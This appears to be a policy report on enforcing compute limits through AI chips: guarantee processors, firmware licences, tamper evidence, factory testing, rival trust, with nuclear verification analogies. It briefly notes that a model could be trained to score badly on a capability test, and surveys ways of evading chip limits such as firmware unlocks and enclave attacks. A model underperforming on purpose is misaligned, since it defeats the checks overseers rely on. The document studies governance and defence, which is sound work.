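Petrie and Aarne show how guarantee processors could enforce a limit on the total operations used to train a model. Each processor keeps a table that counts the operations of every chip that has contributed to its data. When a chip sends results to another, it sends the table too, and the receiving processor updates its own table with any higher counts.

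Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents the same work from being counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The total is 3,000, but if the first chip added that incoming total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. A table of counts for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

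An owner could still load a half-trained model and describe it as ordinary data, which would hide the operations already used to train it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring auditors to approve large inputs, or having the device accept them only after a delay. If every run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and its results could not be loaded back into the system for three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the nine waits between them would take 27 months.

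### Expiring firmware and fallback rules

Owners have little reason to install an update that restricts them, but each licence could require a minimum firmware version, which would force them to update. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month licence could still ignore a new rule for up to three months. The question of who would have to approve such an update is both political and technical.

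When a chip's licence or rules expire, it could fall back to a basic set of permissions that nobody can withdraw. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares these permissions to a bill of rights for chip owners. They might allow small groups of chips to do anything, and larger groups to run only approved models. A hospital could then keep using a diagnostic model even if its government quarrelled with the licensing authority.

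A flaw in the fallback rules would be hard to fix. The authority could not force owners to install a correction, because owners who refused would stay on the fallback rules. Officials might also approve a model as safe and learn later that it was dangerous.

Even at a very low fallback speed, the chips in a large data centre can do a lot of computation together. At 1 per cent of their normal speed, 32,000 H100s do as much work as 320 at full speed, enough for 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban any training run above that level. A regime with such a low limit would have to either switch unlicensed chips off completely or restrict both their speed and how many could work together.

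### What a chip can check

A rule built into a chip can only use information that reaches the chip. Some facts a regulator wants are easy to measure on the chip, but others depend on people and events outside the data centre.

| Question | Can the device check it? |
|---|---|
| How much work has this chip done? | Yes, with a protected counter |
| How many operations went into this model? | Yes, if every contributing chip keeps count and someone checks outside data |
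| Which chips are exchanging data? | Yes, through their encryption keys |
| Is the chip in an allowed country? | Approximately, with location pings |
| Is the software on an approved list? | Yes, through its signature |
| Did the model pass an agreed test? | Yes, but the test may miss a dangerous ability |
| Is the model dangerous? | No |
| What does the owner intend to do with the results? | No |

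*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects chips to enforce a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses only where the calculations differ, because a device cannot detect intent. The device could, however, test a model's abilities during training and stop the run if the score exceeded a limit. This comes closest to checking for danger directly, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. The testers could make such cheating harder by keeping the questions secret, since the device can run a test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's weights to the tester. A developer might still guess what kind of ability the test covered.

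Petrie and Aarne also consider giving developers access to the chips only through approved software tools. If the tools offered no way to run a forbidden kind of training, the device would not have to recognise it. This would produce fewer false alarms than classifying workloads. However, researchers would have to work within the tools' limits, and any flaw in the tools could let them bypass those limits.

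Developers could also divide a large system into models that each stay below the limit. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each question to one or more specialised models. If the router runs on ordinary computers outside the sealed devices, a guarantee processor may detect only one specialist and count it as a complete model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that using smaller specialists would make the whole system less capable, so limits might still work if regulators account for this when setting them.

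Models that leave the sealed devices cause a similar problem, because an owner could train them further or combine them elsewhere. According to the report, this would probably improve a model no more than a tenfold increase in computing power would. A regulator worried about models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could therefore allow unencrypted models to leave only if they were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Above that level, the device could encrypt the weights so that only other approved devices could use them.

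These difficulties have made the design's supporters less ambitious. The August 2024 memo predicted that chips would check their own compliance so well that governments would not need chip registries, location tracking or inspections. By April 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple had concluded that this was unlikely to be feasible, at least in early versions. They expected that owners would have to send the authorities some information and that inspectors would occasionally have to visit the devices, which requires a registry of who has them. On this view, the sealed processor would supplement nuclear-style inspections rather than replace them.

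### From memo to prototype

The August 2024 memo set a goal of demonstrating "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It rated the parts of the design between 2 and 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. The goal was for every part to reach at least level 7, which usually means a working prototype in realistic conditions.

Petrie and Aarne thought a major effort to build a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million, but the money available was modest. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) estimated that a special funding round would distribute $1 million to $4 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) names the funders as Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. The grant database Longterm Wiki also lists a 2024 grant of $500,000 from Tallinn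 to Saturn Data for work on prototypes.

Engineers have built some of the pieces. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail from outside the chip. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures to protect AI hardware from physical attack, according to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h, but the advertisement doesn't show that the company has a finished product. In April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated the full guarantee-processor design or Petrie's embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks. On that evidence, the memo's supporters missed their target for the complete system.

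The firmware licence looks much closer to use because it needs no new circuits and does only one thing. Baker and colleagues give another reason to prefer simple mechanisms. They expect rules enforced on AI chips to have flaws that governments and companies could repair only with a major effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips. They think the risk is greatest for complex or changing rules, which are the kind the guarantee processor is meant to enforce.

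### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' records, export controls and physical inspections are rated deployable now. Software-based location checks are rated near-term. The measures rated speculative include connection limits built into the chip and a system that requires several governments to sign before a large training run can start.

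Ansari then asks which of the 20 would suit domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a treaty with many members or voluntary action by companies. Six form the core of a treaty.

| Core of a treaty | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Signed claims from guarantee processors | Needs research and development |
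| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research and development |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Partly deployable now, the rest near-term |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. That is true of the four that depend on new technology, but inspections and factory controls are important exceptions. Governments could start a treaty with those two, as the nuclear regime did, and add devices as they became reliable. The agreement would be more intrusive and less precise at first, but governments would not have to wait for the guarantee processor.

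The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, and Ansari chose the less optimistic rating where sources disagreed. Secret research by governments or chip companies may have gone further. Even so, the evidence supports Ansari's advice to fund the research before passing laws that depend on its success.

Regulators could start with the counters already built into the H100, which track operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for measuring use but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults and firmware can access them. They might be good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies. Ansari favours the sealed guarantee processor for checks between rival states.

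Chip makers also need a reason to pay for features that most of their customers do not want. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department define security features and exempt chips with those features from new export restrictions. Nvidia could then recover the cost through sales it would otherwise lose, much as Intel earns money from features that customers pay to unlock.

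## Judging whether limits on a chip can be removed or avoided

The buyer of an AI chip keeps it for years and may try to remove its limits, or avoid them by using other chips that never had any. Whether a limit is strong enough depends on who is likely to attack it and how many chips they need.

### Firms, well-funded groups and states

Ansari divides attackers into three classes and proposes a standard of security for each.

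| Attacker | Likely attacks | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Firms avoiding licence costs or reports | Mostly software: altered firmware, disguised work, errors in the licence check | Breaking the limit costs more than obeying it |
| Well-funded groups in a country that tolerates them | Physical attacks on selected chips as well | Breaking the limit costs more than obeying it |
| States | Specialised laboratories that can open and alter chips, and sabotage of production | The attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

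Ansari thinks that signed firmware and other existing techniques can in principle stop the firms. But the RAND researchers Ansari cites warn that the H100's security features were meant for cloud computing and do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

The standard for states suits a treaty better than an export control. A government that has signed a treaty and admits inspectors has to worry about leaving evidence of tampering, but one that welcomes smuggled chips does not. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) therefore distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It says such evidence could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips. Where they cannot, the chip has to withstand the attack by itself, which is much harder.

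### Why software attacks spread

Someone who finds a flaw in a chip's firmware can turn the attack into a program and give it to every owner of that chip. Someone who gets past the limit by opening the chip has to start again on the next one. The difference shows up in the cost:

cost per chip = cost of finding the attack ÷ number of chips + cost of repeating it on one chip

Suppose it costs $10 million to find either kind of attack. Each additional chip then costs $10 to attack by running a program, or $20,000 to attack by opening and altering the chip.

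| Chips unlocked | Software attack, per chip | Physical attack, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,010 | $120,000 |
| 32,000 | $320 | $20,300 |

The software and physical attacks differ little in cost for 100 chips. For the 32,000 H100s in a large training run, which cost roughly $30,000 each, the software attack adds about 1 per cent to the purchase price and the physical attack adds two-thirds. The physical attack is also slow, because if a team of specialists needs a day for each chip, a hundred teams would take 320 days.

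Ansari concludes that physical attacks do not scale, even for states. That holds for violators who need thousands of unlocked chips, but some need very few. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model from a protected system, after which anyone can copy it.

A physical attack on one chip can also compromise other machines if it reveals a secret that works on them. An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can make any number of computers pose as that chip. Designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, because the regulator can then cancel the stolen one. But the regulator first has to notice the theft, perhaps because the same chip seems to be in two places.

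### Nvidia's limit on mining

The closest precedent for restricting one use of a general-purpose chip is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced for a gaming card due on 25 February 2021. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia accidentally released software that could remove the limit, then restored the limit with another release. Owners who wanted to mine had a strong incentive to keep the earlier software.

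In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced a program that got round Nvidia's hash rate limit (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate*, 2022). NiceHash also recovered 90 per cent of full speed on cards with the third version of the limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Miners only had to download the program.

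Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit held, at least partly, for about 14 of the 19 months in which it mattered. That is a fair result for a measure meant to get more cards to gamers, but it would be a poor one for AI chips, which stay useful for much longer than 14 months. An operating licence would probably be simpler to enforce, but one mistaken software release could undo it in the same way.

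### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is an area of a processor that prevents the server's owner from reading or altering the programs running in it. Nvidia's confidential computing extends this protection to AI chips, and most proposals for attestation depend on similar protection.

Server enclaves have a poor security record. Ansari lists several successful attacks on Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, which researchers published between 2018 and 2020. Intel issued fixes, but researchers found new flaws.

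In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack named TEE.Fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted cryptographic keys, including Intel's secret attestation keys, from the enclaves of Intel and AMD server processors. They could then read a customer's data and return false results while the server still passed its attestation check. The stolen attestation keys also let them undermine Nvidia's protection and run AI work outside the enclave without the customer knowing. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the equipment costs less than $1,000. There was no evidence of its use outside the laboratory.

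Ansari expects firms to rely mostly on software attacks, but a firm that owns its servers and has the skill could also carry out this physical attack for $1,000.

Researchers have found more problems in 2026. In July, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported a flaw in a protocol that carries attestations over the internet. A customer could check a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real services, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described another successful attack, which someone who controls an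 Intel or AMD server can carry out.

Outsiders have had less chance to test Nvidia's part of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. If researchers have published fewer flaws in it than in Intel's enclaves, that may only be because fewer people have been able to examine it.

### What the makers promised

AMD said after the October 2025 finding that it had no plans to fix the problem, because its enclave is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says the finding does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

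Nvidia promises somewhat more. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats the company aims to resist and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. But according to the same document, Nvidia's protection requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own enclave. Nvidia's promise therefore depends partly on Intel or AMD, neither of which has promised to resist basic physical attacks.

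Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, rejects the makers' defence because, in his view, physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to guard against. The makers have a reasonable answer for cloud computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that enclave designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep the loss of speed very low. Customers must therefore trust the cloud company to guard the building. Most can accept this, since a large cloud company has little to gain from breaking into its own servers.

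A control regime can't rely on the owner of the building to keep attackers away from the servers, because the owner is the party the regulator wants to check, and nobody else can be trusted to do it either. Attestation from today's chips may be good enough for a cooperative cloud company, but not for an owner who wants to cheat and has a competent engineer.

Better locks exist, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets iPhones and MacBooks run only legitimate system software and which CNAS calls highly reliable. Chip makers can also fix flaws that they never promised to protect against. AMD issued fixes for another flaw that requires physical access to exploit, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that the attack falls outside the threat model for AMD's enclave.

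### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors use seals to detect whether a government has opened a container, not to prevent it from doing so. The IAEA's traditional metal seal is a small cap that closes over the ends of a wire, which anyone can cut with pliers. Before issuing the seal, the agency records the unique marks inside the cap. When inspectors bring the seal back, they compare the marks with the record to check that nobody has replaced it. Newer electronic seals send light through an optical fibre and record the time of every opening.

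The seal only has to be difficult to replace without leaving a trace, but even that is hard to achieve. In the 1990s a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 types of seal and found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all of them. Inspectors can be more confident when a camera also watches the container, because a cheat then has to defeat both the seal and the camera without leaving any inconsistency between them.

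Aarne and Petrie propose similar layers for AI chips. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering, and tamper-resistant cameras would film the racks without revealing what the chips were computing. Each chip would also log when it was switched on and off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. This would make it harder to remove a chip, alter it in a laboratory and put it back.

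Random checks would work well against a state that needed many altered chips. If it hid 32,000 of them among a million chips (3.2 per cent), inspectors who examined 93 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one. If their examination recognised only half of the altered chips, they would need to examine 186 to have the same chance of detecting one. They would also have to repeat the checks more often than every 90 days, because otherwise the state could finish a training run and dispose of the evidence. The IAEA has a tighter deadline for separated plutonium, which a prepared state could turn into bomb parts within weeks, so it aims to detect a loss within about a month.

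Unlike breaking a seal, a software attack may leave no mark on the chip or its case. Inspectors would have to read the firmware directly with their own equipment, because a compromised chip could produce a false report about itself. CNAS suggests offering public prizes for finding flaws in the security features of current chips, so that makers can fix the flaws before smugglers exploit them.

### Testing chips at the factory

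Ansari considers sabotage of production the most serious threat from states. A government that hid a weakness in a whole production run would not have to open any chips, so their cases would show no tampering.

Aarne and Petrie's main defence is their detailed test of 1 in every 1,000 finished devices. Each altered device has a 0.999 chance of escaping it, so the chances for a batch of 1,000 are:

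- no altered device tested: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent
- at least one altered device tested: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent

A footnote in the report gives the correct formula for the second result but labels it as the probability of testing none. The label implies that the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of escaping, when the real chance is 37 per cent. The report's conclusion from the formula is still right.

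| Altered devices | Chance of catching one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance when testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | More than 99.9 per cent |

If the test destroys the chip, testing 1 chip in 100 destroys about 1 per cent of production. For a factory making a million chips a year at $30,000 each, that is $300 million a year, compared with $30 million for testing 1 in 1,000. The higher rate seems worth paying for if a treaty depends on the chips. Neither rate would give much protection against an attacker who needs only one altered device to extract a copy of a model.

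These figures also hold only if a detailed test always detects an altered chip, so Aarne and Petrie add other checks. A party other than the manufacturer would run automatic tests on every guarantee processor, and chips would be assigned to laboratories at random. Intelligence agencies would be invited to try to corrupt the process and rewarded if they succeeded. Detailed tests compare a chip with its approved design, so they would not reveal a weakness in the design itself.

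### Chips already in use

Someone with enough unrestricted chips does not need to remove the limits on other chips. Epoch AI estimated that the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025 were about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million. That total would be enough for about 600 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and companies have installed many more chips since.

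These chips have no compulsory operating licences. Nvidia, the largest supplier, says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". New firmware might add a licence to some chips, but an owner who planned to break the rules would refuse to install it.

Old chips will not go out of use quickly. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, which dates from 2023, costs more than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than supply, so owners have good reason to keep old chips running. At the failure rate recorded at one American supercomputing centre, 0.45 per cent a year, about 96 per cent of chips would still work after eight years, though failures would probably increase with age.

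Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips, then recalling some of them to add limits. They expect the census to find nearly all the chips, because fairly few multinational companies own most of them and already have to keep records for export controls. But they accept that a government could hide a data centre and make its companies falsify the records. They aim to reduce the unrecorded computing power to no more than someone could get from gaming cards.

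### Chips made outside the scheme

A rule about new chips applies only to factories whose governments enforce it. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with features below 14 nanometres, according to a count that Ansari cites. Inspectors could watch that many factories, but some are in China, which has no reason to put American limits into its own chips.

Analysts disagree about how advanced China's chips are. Ansari cites one who considers Chinese chip making "generations behind" in important areas and another who thinks some Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says that China has concentrated on spreading cheap AI models that are nearly as good as the best, largely because American export controls limit its other options.

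Production figures are uncertain and soon out of date. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, the 910C does about 80 per cent as many operations a second as an H100. If Huawei met its target and the chips worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's, a year's production could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

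That is small compared with the world's total, but enough for the Chinese government to train such a model despite limits on American chips. The limits could still stop smaller countries and private groups, as long as China had no chips to spare for them. In June 2025 BIS expected Huawei to deliver most or all of its production inside China.

Strict limits could also make the problem worse. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country, while overly loose controls let buyers evade them. Strict limits built into chips would probably have a similar effect, because a buyer who fears losing access to American chips has a reason to pay for an alternative, even a slower one.

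### How long new limits would take

*Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari adds another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of 5½ to 8 years. If companies started a serious effort in January 2027, the limits would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

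Ansari compares this with how long a few countries will still control advanced chip making and can insist on the limits. That control has eroded by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic case and by about 2036 in the optimistic case. Both dates are rough guesses, but they leave little time. The estimate of 18 months to 4 years dates from January 2024, and nobody had built a complete system by April 2026.

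Chips with limits could supply most of the world's AI computing power fairly quickly once they went on sale. Suppose that computing power doubles every year and every new chip has limits. Chips with limits would then supply half of it after one year and 94 per cent after four years, which is enough to govern the most powerful models.

It is not enough if, as with training thresholds, the danger is a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen. The other 6 per cent would still be the same millions of chips, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, then after 5½ years about 105 H100s could do in 90 days what takes 32,000 today. Progress may well slow down, but even a much smaller improvement would make such a task possible on many old chips.

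Firmware licences could arrive sooner. CNAS suggests starting with simple licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then making chips that show signs of tampering, and only later chips that withstand it. This order makes sense because an early licence is still useful for export control even if some smugglers can break it, and designers would learn what to fix from their attempts.

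### Disposing of old stocks

The chemical and nuclear regimes also had to deal with dangerous goods that existed before the rules did. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty gave them until 2007 to destroy these, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect. Most of the delay arose because leaking, explosive munitions were hard to destroy without poisoning people nearby.

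Under a 1993 agreement with the United States, Russia instead diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads, into some 14,400 tonnes of reactor fuel over 20 years. American power companies bought the fuel, which at times supplied about a tenth of US electricity, and Russia earned around $17 billion. Anyone who wanted to use the fuel in weapons would have to enrich it again.

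AI chips are much easier to destroy than nerve gas shells, since a shredder can do it in minutes while an inspector checks the serial numbers. But their owners want to keep them, and no government is likely to buy them all, because replacing 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion. Adding limits to old chips is more like diluting uranium, because the owner keeps a product that still works. However, diluted uranium stays diluted without anyone guarding a key, whereas the added limits would be only as strong as the firmware or case that enforces them.

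A cheaper rule would let owners keep using registered chips until they replace them, then require the old chips to be handed in for destruction. Aarne and Petrie propose this for guarantee-processor devices that fail. Extending it to working chips would keep old H100s out of the second-hand market, where small groups are most likely to buy them. Owners would lose the resale price, which is high while chips are scarce, so the rule would cost least if introduced after demand falls.

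## Agreeing who sets the rules and why rivals would trust the device

A device that can stop an AI chip gives power to whoever controls the device. A government whose companies own the chips may fear that a rival will use the device to spy on them or switch them off. The rival may fear that the owner has rigged the device to report that the chips are following the rules when they are not. Weapons laboratories have studied both problems since the late 1980s, because they also arise when one country inspects another's nuclear warheads.

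### The host and the inspector

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead and not a decoy. The gamma rays and neutrons it emits could help, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design. An information barrier is an instrument that measures the radiation, analyses the results inside a sealed box and shows only a pass or a fail.

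The host has to be sure that the box reveals nothing except the result, and the inspector has to be sure that the result is real. These needs conflict because the inspector would like to open the box afterwards, but the host cannot allow this if the box may have stored secret data. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser describes the inspector's fear that a host who owns the weapon, builds the instrument and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

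Some information barriers check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare it with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one the inspector picked at random from a missile. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that template systems can work in minutes instead of hours and with simpler detectors, but someone has to store the template, which is secret. After almost thirty years of research, nobody had built an instrument of either kind that satisfied both host and inspector.

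### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an attribute system for plutonium from dismantled weapons. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), they reviewed every available way of measuring the material. Each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on pass-or-fail tests for the presence of plutonium, its isotopic composition and its mass. A watchdog circuit would disable the instrument if anyone opened it.

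The host country would build the instrument, so the IAEA could not use its normal checks for tampering. The agency planned to test the instrument on plutonium samples, some that should pass and some that should fail. But a rigged instrument could give correct readings during the test and false ones later, when someone triggered a hidden switch. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, called authentication its most challenging task.

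The Trilateral Initiative produced a workable method and a draft legal agreement. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared it a success and ended it, leaving individual states to negotiate agreements with the IAEA. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), those negotiations never took place. Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

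### British and Norwegian exercises

Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their engineers designed the instrument together. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes the first field test of two prototypes, in June 2009 at a mock weapons plant in Norway. By 2012 the engineers could test a later version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. This version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. The engineers also wrote the software in two programming languages to find out which would be easier for the other side to check.

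In December 2010 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norwegians as inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not fully understand the site, or judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, still describes the instrument as a research tool, though they believed that designing it jointly had helped build confidence. According to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence can also disappear quickly. Inspectors of a data centre would face the same problem as the Norwegians. Even a completely trustworthy guarantee processor would not reassure them if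 they could not find out what else was in the building.

### A processor nobody could have planned to subvert

Kütt and Glaser tried to remove the fear of rigged electronics by running their instrument on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, when nobody could have planned a hidden flaw to defeat an inspection system that did not yet exist. The processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and rebuilt the whole circuit, whereas an H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors.

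The computer sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts with those in a template:

difference = sum over all bands of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

A band with 100 counts in the template and 120 in the measurement adds 4 to the total. The two sides would agree in advance on the largest total that counts as a match. The prototype detected small differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes, but the researchers tested it on laboratory sources such as caesium-137, not warheads.

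The old processor solves only part of the problem, because the instrument also needs two new circuit cards and a program, and a host could tamper with any of them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) raises this concern about software and proposes analogue circuits that run no program. In a test, such circuits distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium decoy.

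A 6502 would be far too slow to check an AI chip's traffic. But the small security blocks that Petrie proposes to scatter across a chip have a little under 40,000 transistors each, only about nine times as many as a 6502. Engineers from rival countries could probably check the design of one block completely. Confirming that a finished chip matches the design would be much harder, because the blocks would sit among 80 billion transistors with features hundreds of times finer than the 6502's.

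### Nvidia and the Chinese regulator

The owner of an AI chip also fears that the device could disable the chip, whereas an information barrier cannot disable the warhead it measures. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

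Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and no way for anyone to access or control them remotely.

In a blog post that August, NVIDIA argued that kill switches would be dangerous whoever held them, because hackers could use them too. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can lock after a theft, because those functions are optional and the owner controls them.

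Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way to decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that gave the government access, and so make calls it could not decrypt. The example only partly supports Nvidia, because it mainly shows that owners may defeat a built-in control. American telephone networks are a better example of the danger Nvidia describes. A 1994 law requires phone companies to make wiretapping possible, and in 2024 US officials said Chinese hackers had broken into several companies and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

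*מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, November 2026) presents Representative Bill Foster's account of private talks with Nvidia about chip tracking as a secret admission that contradicts the company's public position. This overstates the contradiction, because pings can track chips without a kill switch. But according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, tracking and backdoors raise the same commercial problem for Nvidia, since either could lead foreign customers to stop trusting its chips.

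Outsiders cannot verify a denial from Nvidia, because they cannot inspect the whole design. Nvidia also signs the firmware for its chips, so a buyer has to trust every future update as well as the chip. So one company, subject to American law, currently decides what software may control most of the world's AI chips.

### How buyers reacted

After the summons, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

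Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese chip makers' share reached 41 per cent (Mills, 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). Mills attributes the shift to American export controls. The backdoor dispute can explain only a small part of the shift, since the dispute began more than halfway through 2025.

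Other evidence suggests that Chinese buyers worried less than their government did. Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips abroad, and smugglers kept finding customers for the chips. These buyers apparently thought the chips' speed outweighed any risk of a hidden switch. A compulsory, openly declared switch might change their minds, particularly if Huawei's chips become nearly as good.

### Open designs and joint designs

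*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that the guarantee processor be fully open source, so that every government can examine it. Several open projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, already publish designs for a root of trust. Aarne and Petrie think patient, open review would produce safer designs than chip companies do when rushing to release products before their competitors.

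Publishing a design does not reveal why its designers made each choice. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency helped shape an encryption standard called DES, and many people suspected that unexplained changes to its tables hid a weakness. Around 1990 researchers found that the tables protected against an attack that had not been publicly known. There was better reason to suspect a later American standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2007 two researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, and the US government withdrew it in 2014.

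Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together, with each side justifying its choices to the other's engineers. They think this matters most for the sealed case, because engineers can check software and circuit logic mathematically but have no comparable method for a physical barrier. The British-Norwegian project supports the idea but also shows how slow joint design is. Two friendly countries took about five years from the project's start to reach a plutonium test of one fairly simple instrument. The United States and China would be designing something far more complicated with much less goodwill.

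### Duplicate processors and random choice

If two rival blocs cannot design a processor together, each could build its own to the same specification. Aarne and Petrie propose sending everything through both processors and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little, because the other would not produce the same output. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the pair as long as the blocs did not conspire. The mechanism that compares the outputs would also need to be protected, perhaps by two nested cases, each built by a different bloc.

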